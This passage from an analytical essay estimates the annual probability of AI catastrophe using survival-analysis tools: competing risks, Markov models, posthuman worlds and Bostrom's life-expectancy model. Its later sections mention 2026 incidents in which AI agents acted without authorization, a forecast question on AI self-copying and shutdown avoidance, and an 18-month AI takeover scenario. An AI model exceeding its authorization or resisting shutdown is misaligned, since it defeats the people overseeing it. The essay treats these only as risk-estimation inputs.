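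With a huge later population, this effect outweighs the evidence from survival. The woman's survival favours the lower hazard by 20 to 1, but under SSA her early place in history favours the higher one by 30 to 1. Her credence in the higher hazard therefore rises from 50% to 60%, despite three centuries of safety. This is the doomsday argument again, and anyone who rejects it can accept the figure in the envelope. Accepting the argument gives a reason to worry that does not depend on any bias in the safety record.

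Neither rule supports the objector's figure of 0.505%. If many worlds were split evenly between the two hazards, survivors in year 301 who kept even odds would think half of the remaining worlds were dangerous, but only about one in 20 would be. This comparison is less decisive if AI is equally dangerous in every world, because there would then be no mixture of worlds to count. But survival would still be more probable under the lower hazard, and the woman would need a reason to ignore that.

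If her even odds already took the 300 safe years into account, 0.505% would be the right estimate, because updating on her survival would count those years twice. This would be the case if she got the odds from engineers in her own time who had studied the whole safety record and still could not decide between the two hazards.

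## Competing risks and the other ways exposure to AI catastrophe can end

A world can stop being exposed to AI catastrophe without suffering one. Over three centuries, a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic might destroy it first, or it might reach a secure state, in which an AI catastrophe can no longer happen. The observer in year 301 has so far left out these possibilities when comparing possible rates of AI catastrophe. With them included, the risk in year 301 depends on both how dangerous exposure is and whether the world is still exposed.

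Statisticians call an event a competing risk if it prevents the event being studied from happening. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data in the Presence of Competing Risks*, give the example of a study of deaths from heart disease, in which a patient who dies of cancer can no longer die of heart disease. A competing risk can also be a good event. Reaching a secure state counts as one, just as humanity dying out in a pandemic does, because either would rule out a later AI catastrophe.

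### Hazard and incidence

With competing risks, there are two ways to measure the danger from one cause. The cause-specific hazard is the rate at which events from that cause occur among those who have not yet had any of the events. The cumulative incidence is the probability, judged from the start, that an event from that cause will occur by a given date and before any competing event.

When there is only one risk, each measure determines the other, and the probability of catastrophe by time t is 1 − exp(−H(t)). With several risks, that formula overstates the probability of each, because it doesn't account for people whom the other causes remove first. Austin and colleagues studied patients hospitalized with heart failure in Ontario. A standard method that ignores competing risks put their chance of dying of cardiovascular disease within five years at 43.0%, a figure that describes hypothetical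 patients who cannot die of anything else. The cumulative incidence was 36.8%.

A factor can also change one measure without changing the other. In the same study, patients with cancer were substantially less likely to die of heart disease because many of them died of cancer first. Among patients still alive at any given time, those with cancer died of heart disease at about the same rate as those without it.

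### A world with three exits

Suppose an exposed world has these constant annual rates, all invented for illustration:

- 0.5% for an AI catastrophe
- 0.1% for some other disaster that ends civilization
- 2% for reaching a secure state, perhaps with the help of an aligned superintelligence

For simplicity, a secure world is also safe from other disasters. Worlds then leave exposure at a total rate of 2.6% a year. In whatever year a world leaves, the chance that AI catastrophe is the reason is 0.5 in 2.6, so

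chance that AI catastrophe ever happens = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1 + 2) = 19%

The same calculation gives 4% for other disasters and 77% for the secure state. To find the cumulative incidence by a given year, we multiply each figure by the chance that the world has left exposure by then:

cumulative incidence of AI catastrophe by year t = 0.19 × (1 − exp(−0.026t))

| Year | Still exposed | AI catastrophe | Other disaster | Secure | Average AI hazard among surviving worlds |
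|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 50 | 27% | 14% | 2.8% | 56% | 0.16% |
| 100 | 7.4% | 18% | 3.6% | 71% | 0.047% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 19% | 3.8% | 76% | 0.004% |
| 300 | 0.04% | 19% | 3.8% | 77% | 0.0003% |

If we had ignored the other ways exposure can end, we would have estimated the chance of AI catastrophe at 39% by year 100 and 78% by year 300.

If 1,000 worlds start out exposed, about 786 survive to year 100. Of these, 712 are secure and 74, or about 9%, are still exposed. The annual hazard averaged across the survivors is about 0.05%, but no single world has that hazard. The secure worlds face none, and the exposed ones still face 0.5%, as in year 1.

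Unlike the fall caused by survivor selection, this fall in average risk is mostly due to worlds becoming safer. Each world becomes safe in the year it reaches the secure state, while worlds that are still exposed become no safer. By year 300, a survivor who knows only her world's age should estimate next year's risk at about 1 in 375,000. If she learns that her world never became secure, perhaps because companies are still building AI systems that nobody fully controls, her estimate should rise to 1 in 200.

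The phrase "given that it has not happened before" in the definition of annual hazard is ambiguous about which worlds to count. In year 100, the hazard is 0.5% if only exposed worlds are counted and 0.047% if all survivors are. Medical statisticians sometimes use a third measure, the subdistribution hazard, which also includes subjects who have already died of something else. Here it would include worlds destroyed by other disasters, since they never suffered an AI catastrophe, and the figure would be 0.045%. This measure is useful for predicting how many worlds will end through AI, but not for estimating next year's risk in a world that has survived.

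### Why a lower total need not mean safer AI

Halving the AI hazard would cut the chance that an AI catastrophe ever happens from 19% to about 11%. Doubling the rate at which worlds become secure would have about the same effect. So would raising the hazard of other disasters from 0.1% to 2% a year, because wars and pandemics would then destroy many worlds before AI could. *Methods of competing risks flexible parametric modeling*, a study of which disease HIV patients develop first, makes the general point that a higher hazard from competing events lowers the chance that the event of interest comes first. Of the three changes, only halving the AI hazard would make next year safer from AI for a world that is still exposed.

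At the 2% rate, an exposed world would take 50 years on average to become secure if nothing destroyed it first. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Shulman's view that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero "within a few centuries if civilization survives". A rate of 0.5% a year, or an average wait of 200 years, may be closer to what he has in mind. An exposed world then has a 45% chance of an AI catastrophe and the same chance of becoming secure. About 8% of the worlds that survive to year 300 are still exposed, and the average hazard across all surviving worlds is 0.04%, nearly 150 times the figure in the table. A modest disagreement about how soon security arrives can therefore change the estimated risk in year 301 more than a large disagreement about how dangerous AI is.

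### If the secure state leaks or does not exist

A world might not stay secure. A guardian AI could fail, or a later government could abolish the controls. To allow for this, we need a model in which a world can become exposed again.

Ismam, in *existential risk modelling with continuous time markov*, borrows a model from insurance and medicine in which patients move back and forth between health and sickness and can die from either state. The model is a Markov chain, so the chance of each move depends only on the present state and, in some versions, the date. Ismam proposes adding "elevated states" to models of existential risk. These are conditions, such as 3°C of global warming, that may make an existential catastrophe more likely but are not themselves one. Sepulveda-Jimenez uses a Markov chain with competing risks as one of three models of civilizational collapse.

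In the worked example, exposure corresponds to sickness and security to health. Suppose each secure world has a 0.1% chance per year of becoming exposed again. The table compares this case with one where the secure state lasts forever and one where no secure state exists. The last row is for an observer who starts with even odds on the latter two cases.

| Secure state | Survival to year 1,000 | Average AI hazard in year 100 | In year 300 | In year 1,000 | AI catastrophe ever happens |
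|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts forever | 77% | 0.047% | 0.0003% | practically 0 | 19% |
| Leaks at 0.1% a year | 63% | 0.061% | 0.019% | 0.019% | 83% |
| Does not exist | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 83% |
| Even odds on lasting or not existing | 39% | 0.23% | 0.089% | 0.0016% | 51% |

The leak makes little difference in the first century, but by year 300 the average hazard is about 70 times what it would be if security were permanent, and it has almost stopped falling. This happens because 0.1% of secure worlds become exposed again each year, and each of these has about a 19% chance of suffering an AI catastrophe before it becomes secure again. Multiplying the two gives about 0.019% a year, and further survival will not bring the average below that.

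With a leak, every world eventually suffers some catastrophe. AI causes five in six of them, since its hazard is five times that of other disasters. But the number of surviving worlds takes about 3,100 years to halve.

The observer in the last row doesn't know whether her world could ever have become secure. After 300 safe years, she thinks there is only an 18% chance that it couldn't, because worlds without a secure state rarely last that long. Nearly all of her 0.089% estimate comes from that possibility. As with the four survival stories, she would learn more from examining how her world is protected than from waiting another century.

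The Markov assumption is questionable here. It implies that a world is as likely to slip back in its first year of security as after 300 years. Ismam acknowledges that this is a flaw in the medical model, because people who have been sick for a long time are more likely to die, but cannot think of an existential risk for which such effects would be large. They may be large for security, because institutions can become stronger with practice or decay once nobody remembers why they exist. The long-run average hazard depends on which happens.

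### What the order of events cannot reveal

Ismam used Ord's estimates for the coming century to show how competing risks affect one another's probabilities. Nuclear war and climate change each have a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if we consider them separately. When they compete with all the other risks, the chance falls to 0.095% for nuclear war and 0.088% for climate change. The figure for nuclear war falls less because of when Ismam assumed, purely for demonstration, that each risk occurs. The risk from nuclear war peaks around 2050, while the risk from climate change doubles every ten years and so comes mostly at the end of the century, when another catastrophe may already have happened.

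Eliminating the risk of nuclear war lowers the total risk by 0.082 percentage points. This is less than the 0.095% chance that nuclear war would have been the catastrophe, because some of the worlds that avoid nuclear war have a different catastrophe later in the century.

This calculation treats the risks as independent, so that removing one leaves the hazards of the others unchanged. A record of which catastrophe came first cannot test that assumption. Tsiatis (1975) proved this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, for animals that may die of several causes. He gave each animal a potential survival time for each cause, the age at which it would die if that were the only possible cause of death. We observe only the shortest of these times and its cause. Tsiatis showed that some model with independent causes always fits such data perfectly, but infinitely many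 models with dependent causes fit just as well and can imply very different outcomes if one cause disappeared.

He illustrated how large the error could be with two invented causes of death. If only the first existed, 37% of the animals would survive to age 10, in arbitrary units. An analyst who assumed the causes were independent would instead estimate 14% if they were weakly dependent and 0.25% if they were more strongly dependent, even with perfect data on animals exposed to both.

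We can apply his result to the example with three exits. Suppose we had complete records from a vast number of such worlds. By year 100, 18% have suffered an AI catastrophe and 75% have left exposure in another way. These records are consistent with very different answers to how many worlds would have suffered an AI catastrophe by then if there were no other way out. The answer is 39% if the exits are independent, 18% if none of the worlds that left would have suffered one in that time, and 93% if all of them were just about to suffer one when they left.

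There are good reasons to doubt that these risks are independent. Worlds that become secure are probably the careful ones, which would have faced a lower AI hazard even if they had remained exposed. This would make 39% too high. But worlds that destroy themselves in wars may have been about to lose control of their military AI, which would make 39% too low. Austin and colleagues think independent competing risks may be relatively rare in medicine, and there is little reason to expect them to be more common among civilizations.

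War is especially important because it can cause a catastrophe directly and weaken the safeguards against AI. A government that fears defeat may deploy an AI system without proper testing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly lists competitive pressure among the things that may weaken safeguards.

Suppose one kind of world is at war for one year in ten, at random, and its AI hazard is 4.1% in a year of war and 0.1% in a year of peace. Its average hazard is 0.5% a year. A second kind of world has a hazard of 0.5% every year, whether or not it is at war. Someone who knew only when and how each world ended could not tell the two kinds apart. Yet a lasting peace would cut the annual AI hazard to 0.1% in the first kind and leave it at 0.5% in the second.

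Tsiatis concluded that statisticians need to study the biology as well as the times of death. He quotes another author who asked whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. The equivalent question here is whether governments at war are more likely to lose control of their AI systems. Historians could look for evidence in how past wars changed the rules for other dangerous technologies.

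More detailed data can also help. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds, because the analyst also has data on other characteristics of the subjects. In the war example, the dates of the wars would be enough to distinguish the two kinds of world, but only with many worlds to compare. The inhabitants of a single surviving world have no AI catastrophe in their records, so they would have to check whether near misses were more common in wartime.

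### How to count posthuman worlds

The calculations so far assume that we can tell how a world's exposure to AI catastrophe ended. This could be hard in a posthuman state. If people upload their minds to computers and the last biological humans die out, some would call the result survival and others extinction. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, notes that even human survival is open to debate, because it may become unclear what counts as a human being.

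Suppose that only half of the 2% rate in the example leads to a secure world of ordinary humans. The other half leads, with the help of AI, to a posthuman world in which no biological humans remain. We can count the posthuman worlds in three ways:

- As survival, with the danger unchanged. Posthumans face the same AI hazard as humans did, and can become secure at the remaining rate of 1% a year.
- As an exit from exposure. An AI catastrophe can no longer happen to them.
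- As an AI catastrophe. Humanity is extinct, and AI helped to bring this about.

| Posthuman worlds count as | AI catastrophe ever happens | Annual AI hazard while exposed | Average AI hazard in year 100 | In year 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, still exposed | 31% | 0.5% | 0.14% | 0.007% |
| Exit from exposure | 19% | 0.5% | 0.047% | 0.0003% |
| AI catastrophe | 58% | 1.5% | 0.26% | 0.0016% |

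The first two rows differ on whether posthumans would still be in danger from AI, which is a factual question. Because the last two rows differ on what to call the same events, two forecasters could agree on everything that will happen and still give probabilities of 19% and 58%.

*‘Humanity’*, a philosophical paper by Finneron-Burns on the meaning of human extinction, explains that Bostrom and Ord both support counting posthumans as survivors. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and says that if our descendants ceased to be *Homo sapiens*, this "need not be in any sense a catastrophe". Ord values humans because they can respond to moral reasons, and would extend "humanity" to any new moral agents they give rise to. On these views, successors who think, create and flourish carry on what was worth preserving. But they would not necessarily be safe. Minds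 that run on computers could be more vulnerable to a hostile AI than people are, since it might attack or alter them directly.

Reaching a posthuman state might end exposure to AI catastrophe because posthuman minds may be able to protect themselves. They might be as capable as any AI they could build, and they could keep copies of themselves in many places. But the copies, like settlements in space, may share the same weaknesses, and a capable civilization could go on inventing dangerous things, so anyone who treats the posthuman state as an exit has to show that the hazard really ends. The risk of AI making biological humans extinct does end by definition once none are left, just as heart disease cannot kill a patient who has already died of cancer, but this doesn't show that the posthumans are safe.

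Finneron-Burns argues that replacement should count as extinction. She holds that the survival of human bodies is not enough, since humanity would seem to be over if, for example, a virus destroyed everyone's ability to reason. Abilities and achievements are not all that matters either, because then it would be no loss if machines with the same abilities replaced us. Derek Shiller, whom she quotes, argues for an even stronger conclusion, that we should engineer our own extinction to make room for artificial minds if their lives would be much better than ours.

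She avoids this conclusion by defining humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. To justify including bodies, she uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the universe and what matters to us. From the universe's point of view, it may not matter whether humans or machines write the symphonies, but people feel a kinship with their own species. This kinship explains why many would mourn the change. It is less clear that it would give an uploaded person, who remembers a human childhood, any reason to see her own existence as part of a catastrophe.

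An article in Salon (2023) distinguishes "terminal extinction", in which a species ends, from "final extinction", in which it ends without leaving successors. If genetically modified posthumans appeared and the remaining *Homo sapiens* died out, the extinction would be terminal but not final. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* classifies biological extinction as existential on the assumption that it would also end humanity's prospects, but acknowledges that this classification would have to change if successors could preserve those prospects.

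Forecasting questions differ on whether non-biological successors count as humanity. *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* counts only biological creatures who descend from the humans of around the year 2000 through live births, or who could have children with them, and excludes uploaded minds. *If humanity survives to 2100* includes non-biological successors "that biological humans voluntarily turned into".

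One compromise, based on the word "voluntarily", fits the definition of AI catastrophe as extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Becoming posthuman counts as survival if people choose it freely and their successors remain in charge of the future, and as a catastrophe if AI systems impose it. Suppose that half of the posthuman worlds in the example come about in each way, and that those who chose the change are secure. The chance that an AI catastrophe ever happens is then 38%. But voluntary and imposed changes would be hard to tell apart. People might agree to upload because everyone who refused could no longer earn a living or influence a government, and a historian could reasonably call that change either voluntary or imposed.

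## What very long human lives require of the annual hazard

Several writers expect advanced AI to end ageing, by repairing human bodies or by moving minds onto computers, and think that people could then live for centuries or millennia. Some of the people alive in year 1 might still be alive in year 301. Such long lives require a low annual hazard, because anyone would be very unlikely to live for 1,000 years in a world with a 1% chance of extinction every year. The prediction that people will live that long therefore can't be used to show that the hazard is low, since it already assumes a low hazard.

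Small risks make little difference to people who age, because ageing kills them first. If each cause of death has a constant annual rate, life expectancy is one divided by the sum of the rates, so someone with a life expectancy of 40 more years has a death rate of 2.5% a year. Real death rates rise with age, but a constant rate is close enough for this comparison. An AI hazard of 0.1% a year raises her total to 2.6% and shortens her life expectancy by about a year and a half. If she stopped ageing, and her other risks came to only 0.07% a year, the same AI hazard would more than double her total risk and shorten her life expectancy by about 800 years.

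### Where the 1,400 years come from

Both of these death rates come from Bostrom's 2026 paper, in which he considers whether launching superintelligence would lengthen the lives of people alive today. He gets 40 years of remaining life by subtracting the median age of the world's population, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73. For life after a successful launch, he assumes that rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's mortality at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Between 0.05% and 0.08% of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes, and a constant rate of about 0.07% gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years.

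In his simplest model, people must launch superintelligence now or never. Launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. More generally, if m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ measure the quality of life, then

break-even risk = 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀)

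If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, and didn't change their quality of life, the break-even risk would be 33%.

The 97% therefore depends heavily on the 1,400 years. When a reader complained that the number could as well have been a million, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of AI risk. With a million years, the break-even risk would be 99.996%. If people discounted future years of life at 3% a year, the medium rate in his later models, the break-even risk would be about 44%. If ordinary medicine had already ended ageing, it would be zero, because superintelligence would offer no extra years. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments could push the best launch date back considerably.

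Most critics object to what the model leaves out. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom criticizes it for covering only people alive today, and mostly their well-being rather than their preferences. He thinks that if you asked the average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 would be worth taking for a life of 1,000 years, they would dismiss the question rather than accept even 1%. He also criticizes Bostrom for ignoring consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk.

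A reader of Bostrom's paper tested how much his results depend on leaving out future generations. If the risk of launching starts at 20% and safety research reduces it by 10% a year, the optimal wait in the model is eight months, which gives people a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of that for later generations, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

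Another reader doubted that everyone would benefit. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, the average remaining life of all people would rise by less than five hours.

Bostrom replied to his critics that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under the stated assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also would not endorse its exclusive focus on existing people as a complete view. Haggstrom thinks such disclaimers are a way to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion.

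### A danger that outlasts the launch

Bostrom's model assumes that AI can kill people only at the moment of launch, and this assumption matters more for the question about year 301. If the launch succeeds, the model includes no AI hazard in any later year. The 0.07% does not include AI hazard either, because it comes from the death records of a world that has never had an AI catastrophe.

The table adds a lasting AI hazard to his model. The hazards are illustrative, and each is constant and begins after a successful launch.

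| Lasting annual AI hazard | Life expectancy | Chance of living another 1,000 years | Share of deaths caused by AI | Break-even risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,400 years | 49% | 0 | 97% |
| 0.01% | 1,228 years | 44% | 12% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 583 years | 18% | 58% | 93% |
| 1% | 93 years | 0.002% | 93% | 57% |

If the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is 1%, people who never age can expect to live only about 20 years longer than today's newborns. If the risk is 0.1%, most of them still eventually die in such a catastrophe.

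A lasting hazard also makes it worth waiting longer before launching, because success is worth less. In the example with a 20% initial risk, adding a lasting hazard of 0.1% lengthens the best wait from eight months to 13, and adding one of 1% lengthens it to nearly six years. (This assumes that waiting makes the launch safer but does nothing to lower the lasting hazard.)

Discounting can hide the effect of a lasting hazard. At a discount rate of 3%, a lasting hazard of 0.1% lowers the break-even risk only from 44% to 42%, because the model already gives little weight to the later centuries, when the hazard would do most of its damage.

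### A forecast of living past 1,000

*My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous forecast from 2023, makes a similar assumption. It simulates many possible futures for an American born in 2001. In each one, this person faces the death rates in US actuarial tables, which reach 97% a year at age 120, until artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. The arrival date is random, with a median of 2034, and roughly follows predictions on the forecasting site Metaculus. AGI then kills either everyone or no one, and a later arrival makes survival more likely. If humanity survives, it has an 80% chance of eventually solving ageing, which takes another five years on average.

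| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but humanity never solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before humanity solves ageing | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

The author describes these assumptions about AI safety as relatively pessimistic. A second version uses more conventional inputs, with a median AGI arrival date of 2056 and a risk from AGI that falls from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060. Most people then have a 1% to 4% chance of dying from AGI. One commenter thought five years was far too short to solve ageing, because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age.

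For someone born around 1990, the author estimates a 40% chance of having the option to live indefinitely and guesses that 60% of people would take it. Multiplying the two gives a 24% chance of living past 1,000. In this calculation, nobody dies after humanity solves ageing unless they choose to. The author mentions later existential catastrophes only as a reason humanity might never solve ageing.

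With a lasting AI hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a thousand years is 37%, so the forecast falls from 24% to about 9%. If these people also die from other causes at the rate of healthy 20-year-olds, the forecast falls to about 4%.

The author also expects a given person's chances of reaching 100 and of reaching 1,000 to differ by only single percentage points. If the chances were 25% and 24%, for example, the annual risk of death from all causes would have to be about 0.0045% over those 900 years, or about a sixteenth of the risk that Bostrom assumes before adding any danger from AI.

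### How low the hazard must be

To have at least a probability p of living another T years under a constant, known total hazard h, a person needs

h ≤ −ln(p) / T

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 50% chance of 1,000 years, the limit is 0.693/1,000, or about 0.07% a year. A 90% chance of 1,000 years requires about 0.01% a year, and a 50% chance of a million years requires about 0.00007%.

These limits apply to all causes of death together. The ordinary risks of a healthy 20-year-old already use up the whole 0.07%, which leaves no room for any danger from AI. (People with those risks live for 1,400 years on average but have slightly less than an even chance of reaching 1,000, because a minority with very long lives raises the average.)

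The limits also apply only to catastrophes that kill people. Bostrom thinks it is far from certain that deploying a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone. An AI that had taken permanent control could keep people alive for thousands of years, so a world full of 1,000-year-olds might have suffered an AI catastrophe long ago.

Someone who doesn't know what kind of world she lives in can face a risk this year well above the limit for a known hazard and still have a good chance of a very long life, as in the earlier example of robust and fragile worlds. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI is harmless and a 40% chance that it has a constant hazard of 2% a year, while all other causes together kill 0.01% of people a year. Her chance of living another 1,000 years is 54%, practically all of it from the possibility that AI is harmless. But her risk of dying in the coming year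 is 0.81%, nearly 12 times the limit for a known hazard, because of the possibility that AI is dangerous.

If the annual hazard can vary, very long lives are compatible with almost any level of risk next year. A person could have a 50% chance of dying next year and a 50% chance of living to 1,000, if everyone who survives the year is safe afterwards. Launching a superintelligence could create this pattern, as could any other dangerous step that leads to a secure state.

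### Backup copies and shared failures

Bostrom calls his 1,400 years conservative partly because he leaves out the possibility of uploading minds and backing them up regularly. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, calculated how much backups could help. If a person has N copies, each with an independent chance μ of being destroyed in a given year, the chance of losing all of them that year is μ^N. As long as the surviving copies can replace the lost ones before the next year, the person dies only if every copy is destroyed in the same year.

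With a fixed number of copies, μ^N is just a smaller constant hazard, so death is still certain. The number has to keep growing, but Sandberg and Armstrong prove that it can grow as slowly as the logarithm of time. If the number of copies at time t is the logarithm of t to a base a, where a is between 1 and 1/μ, then

μ^N(t) = t^b, with b < −1

The hazard therefore falls faster than 1/t, which is fast enough to leave some chance of surviving forever.

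Suppose an uploaded person keeps copies of herself, each with a 10% chance of destruction each year. She keeps two copies from year 10, three from year 32 and four from year 100, adding another each time the number of years roughly triples. She needs only 12 copies by year one million, and from year 10 onward she has about a 73% chance of living forever. If she instead adds a copy only each time the number of years grows tenfold, her annual hazard falls roughly as 1/t and she is certain to die eventually.

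Her copies don't have to be completely independent. If half of them always meet the same fate and the rest are independent, she needs about twice as many, which is still a small number. But no number of copies can protect her from a cause that destroys them all at once, as with settlements in space. If such a cause has a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, her life expectancy is at most 1,000 years, and she has at most a 50% chance of surviving 693 years.

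Sandberg and Armstrong expect these shared failures to be the main danger in practice. Some would come from the backup system itself, such as an error in the software that detects and replaces lost copies. Several independent backup systems could guard against that. Others would come from outside, and they set a limit beyond which adding more copies is pointless.

An AI catastrophe could easily destroy all of a person's backup copies at once, since they would share the same weaknesses. Backups might remove most of the 0.07% annual risk from accidents and illness but still leave people exposed to AI. If the AI hazard stayed at 0.1% a year, perfect protection from everything else would raise their life expectancy from 583 years to 1,000.

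Sandberg and Armstrong also point out that if the risk to each copy falls fast enough, even someone with no backups has a chance of living forever. Backups are therefore unnecessary against an AI hazard that falls that fast.

### Predicted long lives are not evidence of safety

It is circular to argue that AI must pose little danger after AGI because people will then live for thousands of years. To predict how long people will live, a forecaster has to assume how likely they are to die each year, including from AI. Bostrom assumed no AI hazard after a successful launch, and the pseudonymous author assumed none after humanity solves ageing. Anyone who infers a low hazard from the 1,400 years or the 24% is only recovering that assumption. Neither writer makes this inference, but a reader easily could.

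A sound argument would need some independent reason to expect a low hazard. *AGI and lock in* suggests a possible one. It claims that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that would very probably pursue a fixed set of values competently for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. If people built such an institution to protect themselves, the AI hazard might stay very low, and long lives could follow. But the claim covers a wide variety of values, so an institution whose values did not include human survival could last just as long.

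Long lives that people have actually lived would be evidence, unlike predicted ones. But a woman who has lived through 300 years of advanced AI can learn almost nothing about the risk of extinction from her age that she couldn't learn from her world's survival over the same period. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone in year 120 would have killed her too, so treating her survival and her world's as separate evidence against such a catastrophe would count the same evidence twice. Her age is better evidence about accidents and disease, which could have killed her without killing everyone else.

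Long lives might also make the world safer, because people with more years ahead of them have more to lose. For someone with 40 years left, removing a 0.1% risk of extinction in the coming year adds about two weeks to life expectancy. For someone who can otherwise expect another 1,400 years, it adds 1.4 years, so people who no longer aged would have a strong selfish reason to spend more on safety. But this effect is strong only if the later hazard is already low. With a lasting AI hazard of 1% a year, people who never aged could expect only another 93 years, and removing that 0.1% risk would add about five weeks.

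## What published forecasts imply for the annual probability

Most of the hazards in the worked examples so far were invented. Forecasters have published real estimates, but they usually give one probability for a whole period, such as the rest of the century. To convert that into an annual hazard, we need to know which event the forecaster meant, how long the period is, and how the hazard changes during it. Forecasters often don't say how the hazard changes, although this makes the biggest difference to year 301.

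### What the record so far rules out

The real-world record is too short to replace these forecasts. If we count three years of exposure, the surgeons' 3/T rule gives a 95% upper limit of one catastrophe a year, which corresponds to an annual probability of 63%. Counting from the chatbots of late 2022 would add a fourth year and lower the limit on the annual probability to 53%. Thirty years without a catastrophe would lower it to 9.5%, and 1,000 years to 0.3%.

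If exposure to the risk has not begun, as Yudkowsky and Soares think, survival so far does not rule out any annual hazard. Even if it has begun, published forecasts imply annual hazards as far apart as 0.002% and 60%, and both are below the upper limit implied by survival so far, so nobody can yet use the absence of a catastrophe to choose between them.

### Incidents that stop short of a catastrophe

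Smaller events might be more informative, such as the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents acted without authorization. An incident of this kind is a precursor if it could have grown into a catastrophe. As long as the hazard is small,

annual hazard = precursors per year × chance that a precursor becomes a catastrophe

We can count precursor incidents, but the count alone doesn't give us the chance that each one becomes a catastrophe. Suppose 60 incidents occur in one year and none becomes a catastrophe. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 5% on the chance for each. Multiplying that by 60 gives a limit of three catastrophes a year, the same limit we would get from one safe year without knowing about any incidents. The number of incidents cancels out because the limit for each one falls in proportion as the number rises.

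To learn more, we need to know how close each incident came to catastrophe. If a catastrophe required three more safeguards to fail, each with an independent 10% chance of failing, then each incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and the hazard is about 6% a year. If an AI system able to defeat one safeguard could defeat all three, the chance is 10% per incident. The world would then have had about a 0.2% chance of getting through the year without a catastrophe, so the safe year is strong evidence against that possibility.

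Incidents show that agents sometimes go beyond what people have allowed, so anyone whose low estimate assumed they never would has to revise it. But the incidents cannot show that these agents were able to cause a catastrophe. A rising count also does not show that AI is becoming more dangerous, since companies may just be running more agents or watching them more closely.

Forecasters expect evidence of this kind to change their minds only a little. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an eight-week project in 2023 with 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptical of the danger. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself autonomously and avoid shutdown.

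The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would move them more than theoretical arguments, and the concerned group said they would worry less if no such demonstration came. But on average, learning whether one had occurred would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. An agent that has only exceeded its instructions has demonstrated much less than one that copies itself and resists shutdown.

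### An 18-month takeoff

The figure of 60% a year comes from the 75% risk in Gan's scenario, which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for regulation published in August 2026. This is the risk of an irreversible AI takeover during the 18-month takeoff from AI that automates all coding to AI that outperforms top experts. If the hazard were constant over those months, it would be about 7.4% a month, or 60% a year, since a 92.6% chance of avoiding takeover each month leaves a 25% chance of avoiding it for all 18 months (0.926^18 ≈ 0.25).

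The AI Futures Project gives these numbers "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. Gan reports that in the group's published forecasts, the median length of this period ranges from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentile from 3.6 to 15.5 years. A 75% risk over 15.5 years is equivalent to a constant annual risk of 8.6%.

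One of the group's proposals would limit each company to an existential risk of 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. In its example, this lowers the total risk to about 40%. Three companies at 1% a month each would reach that total in about 17 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, as in Gan's scenario, the three companies would have to average about 0.6% a month each to keep the total at 40%.

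The group concedes that 1% is, in one sense, enormously high. US aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour, and a company at its limit would run about 14,000 times that risk each hour. The assessors would also have to rely on forecasts, because they could not wait for an irreversible failure and learn from it. Companies would press them to report low numbers, so a company's actual risk could be higher than its official 1%.

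Gan's model combines state and step hazard in one formula:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × exp(−S)

Here F is the capability of the best system. The state hazard, h(F), is a monthly rate. The step hazard, k(F), is the danger per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the speed of development also gives a monthly rate. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both hazards by the same proportion.

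A lab that develops at half speed still takes every step, so its total step hazard is unchanged. But it spends twice as long with each system, which doubles its total state hazard. Gan assumes that the two kinds contribute equally to the cumulative hazard at full speed. If the total risk at full speed is 75%, the world has a one-half chance of surviving each kind. At half speed, if the lab learned nothing about safety in the extra time, the chance of surviving the state hazard would fall to one quarter, and the total risk would rise to 87.5%.

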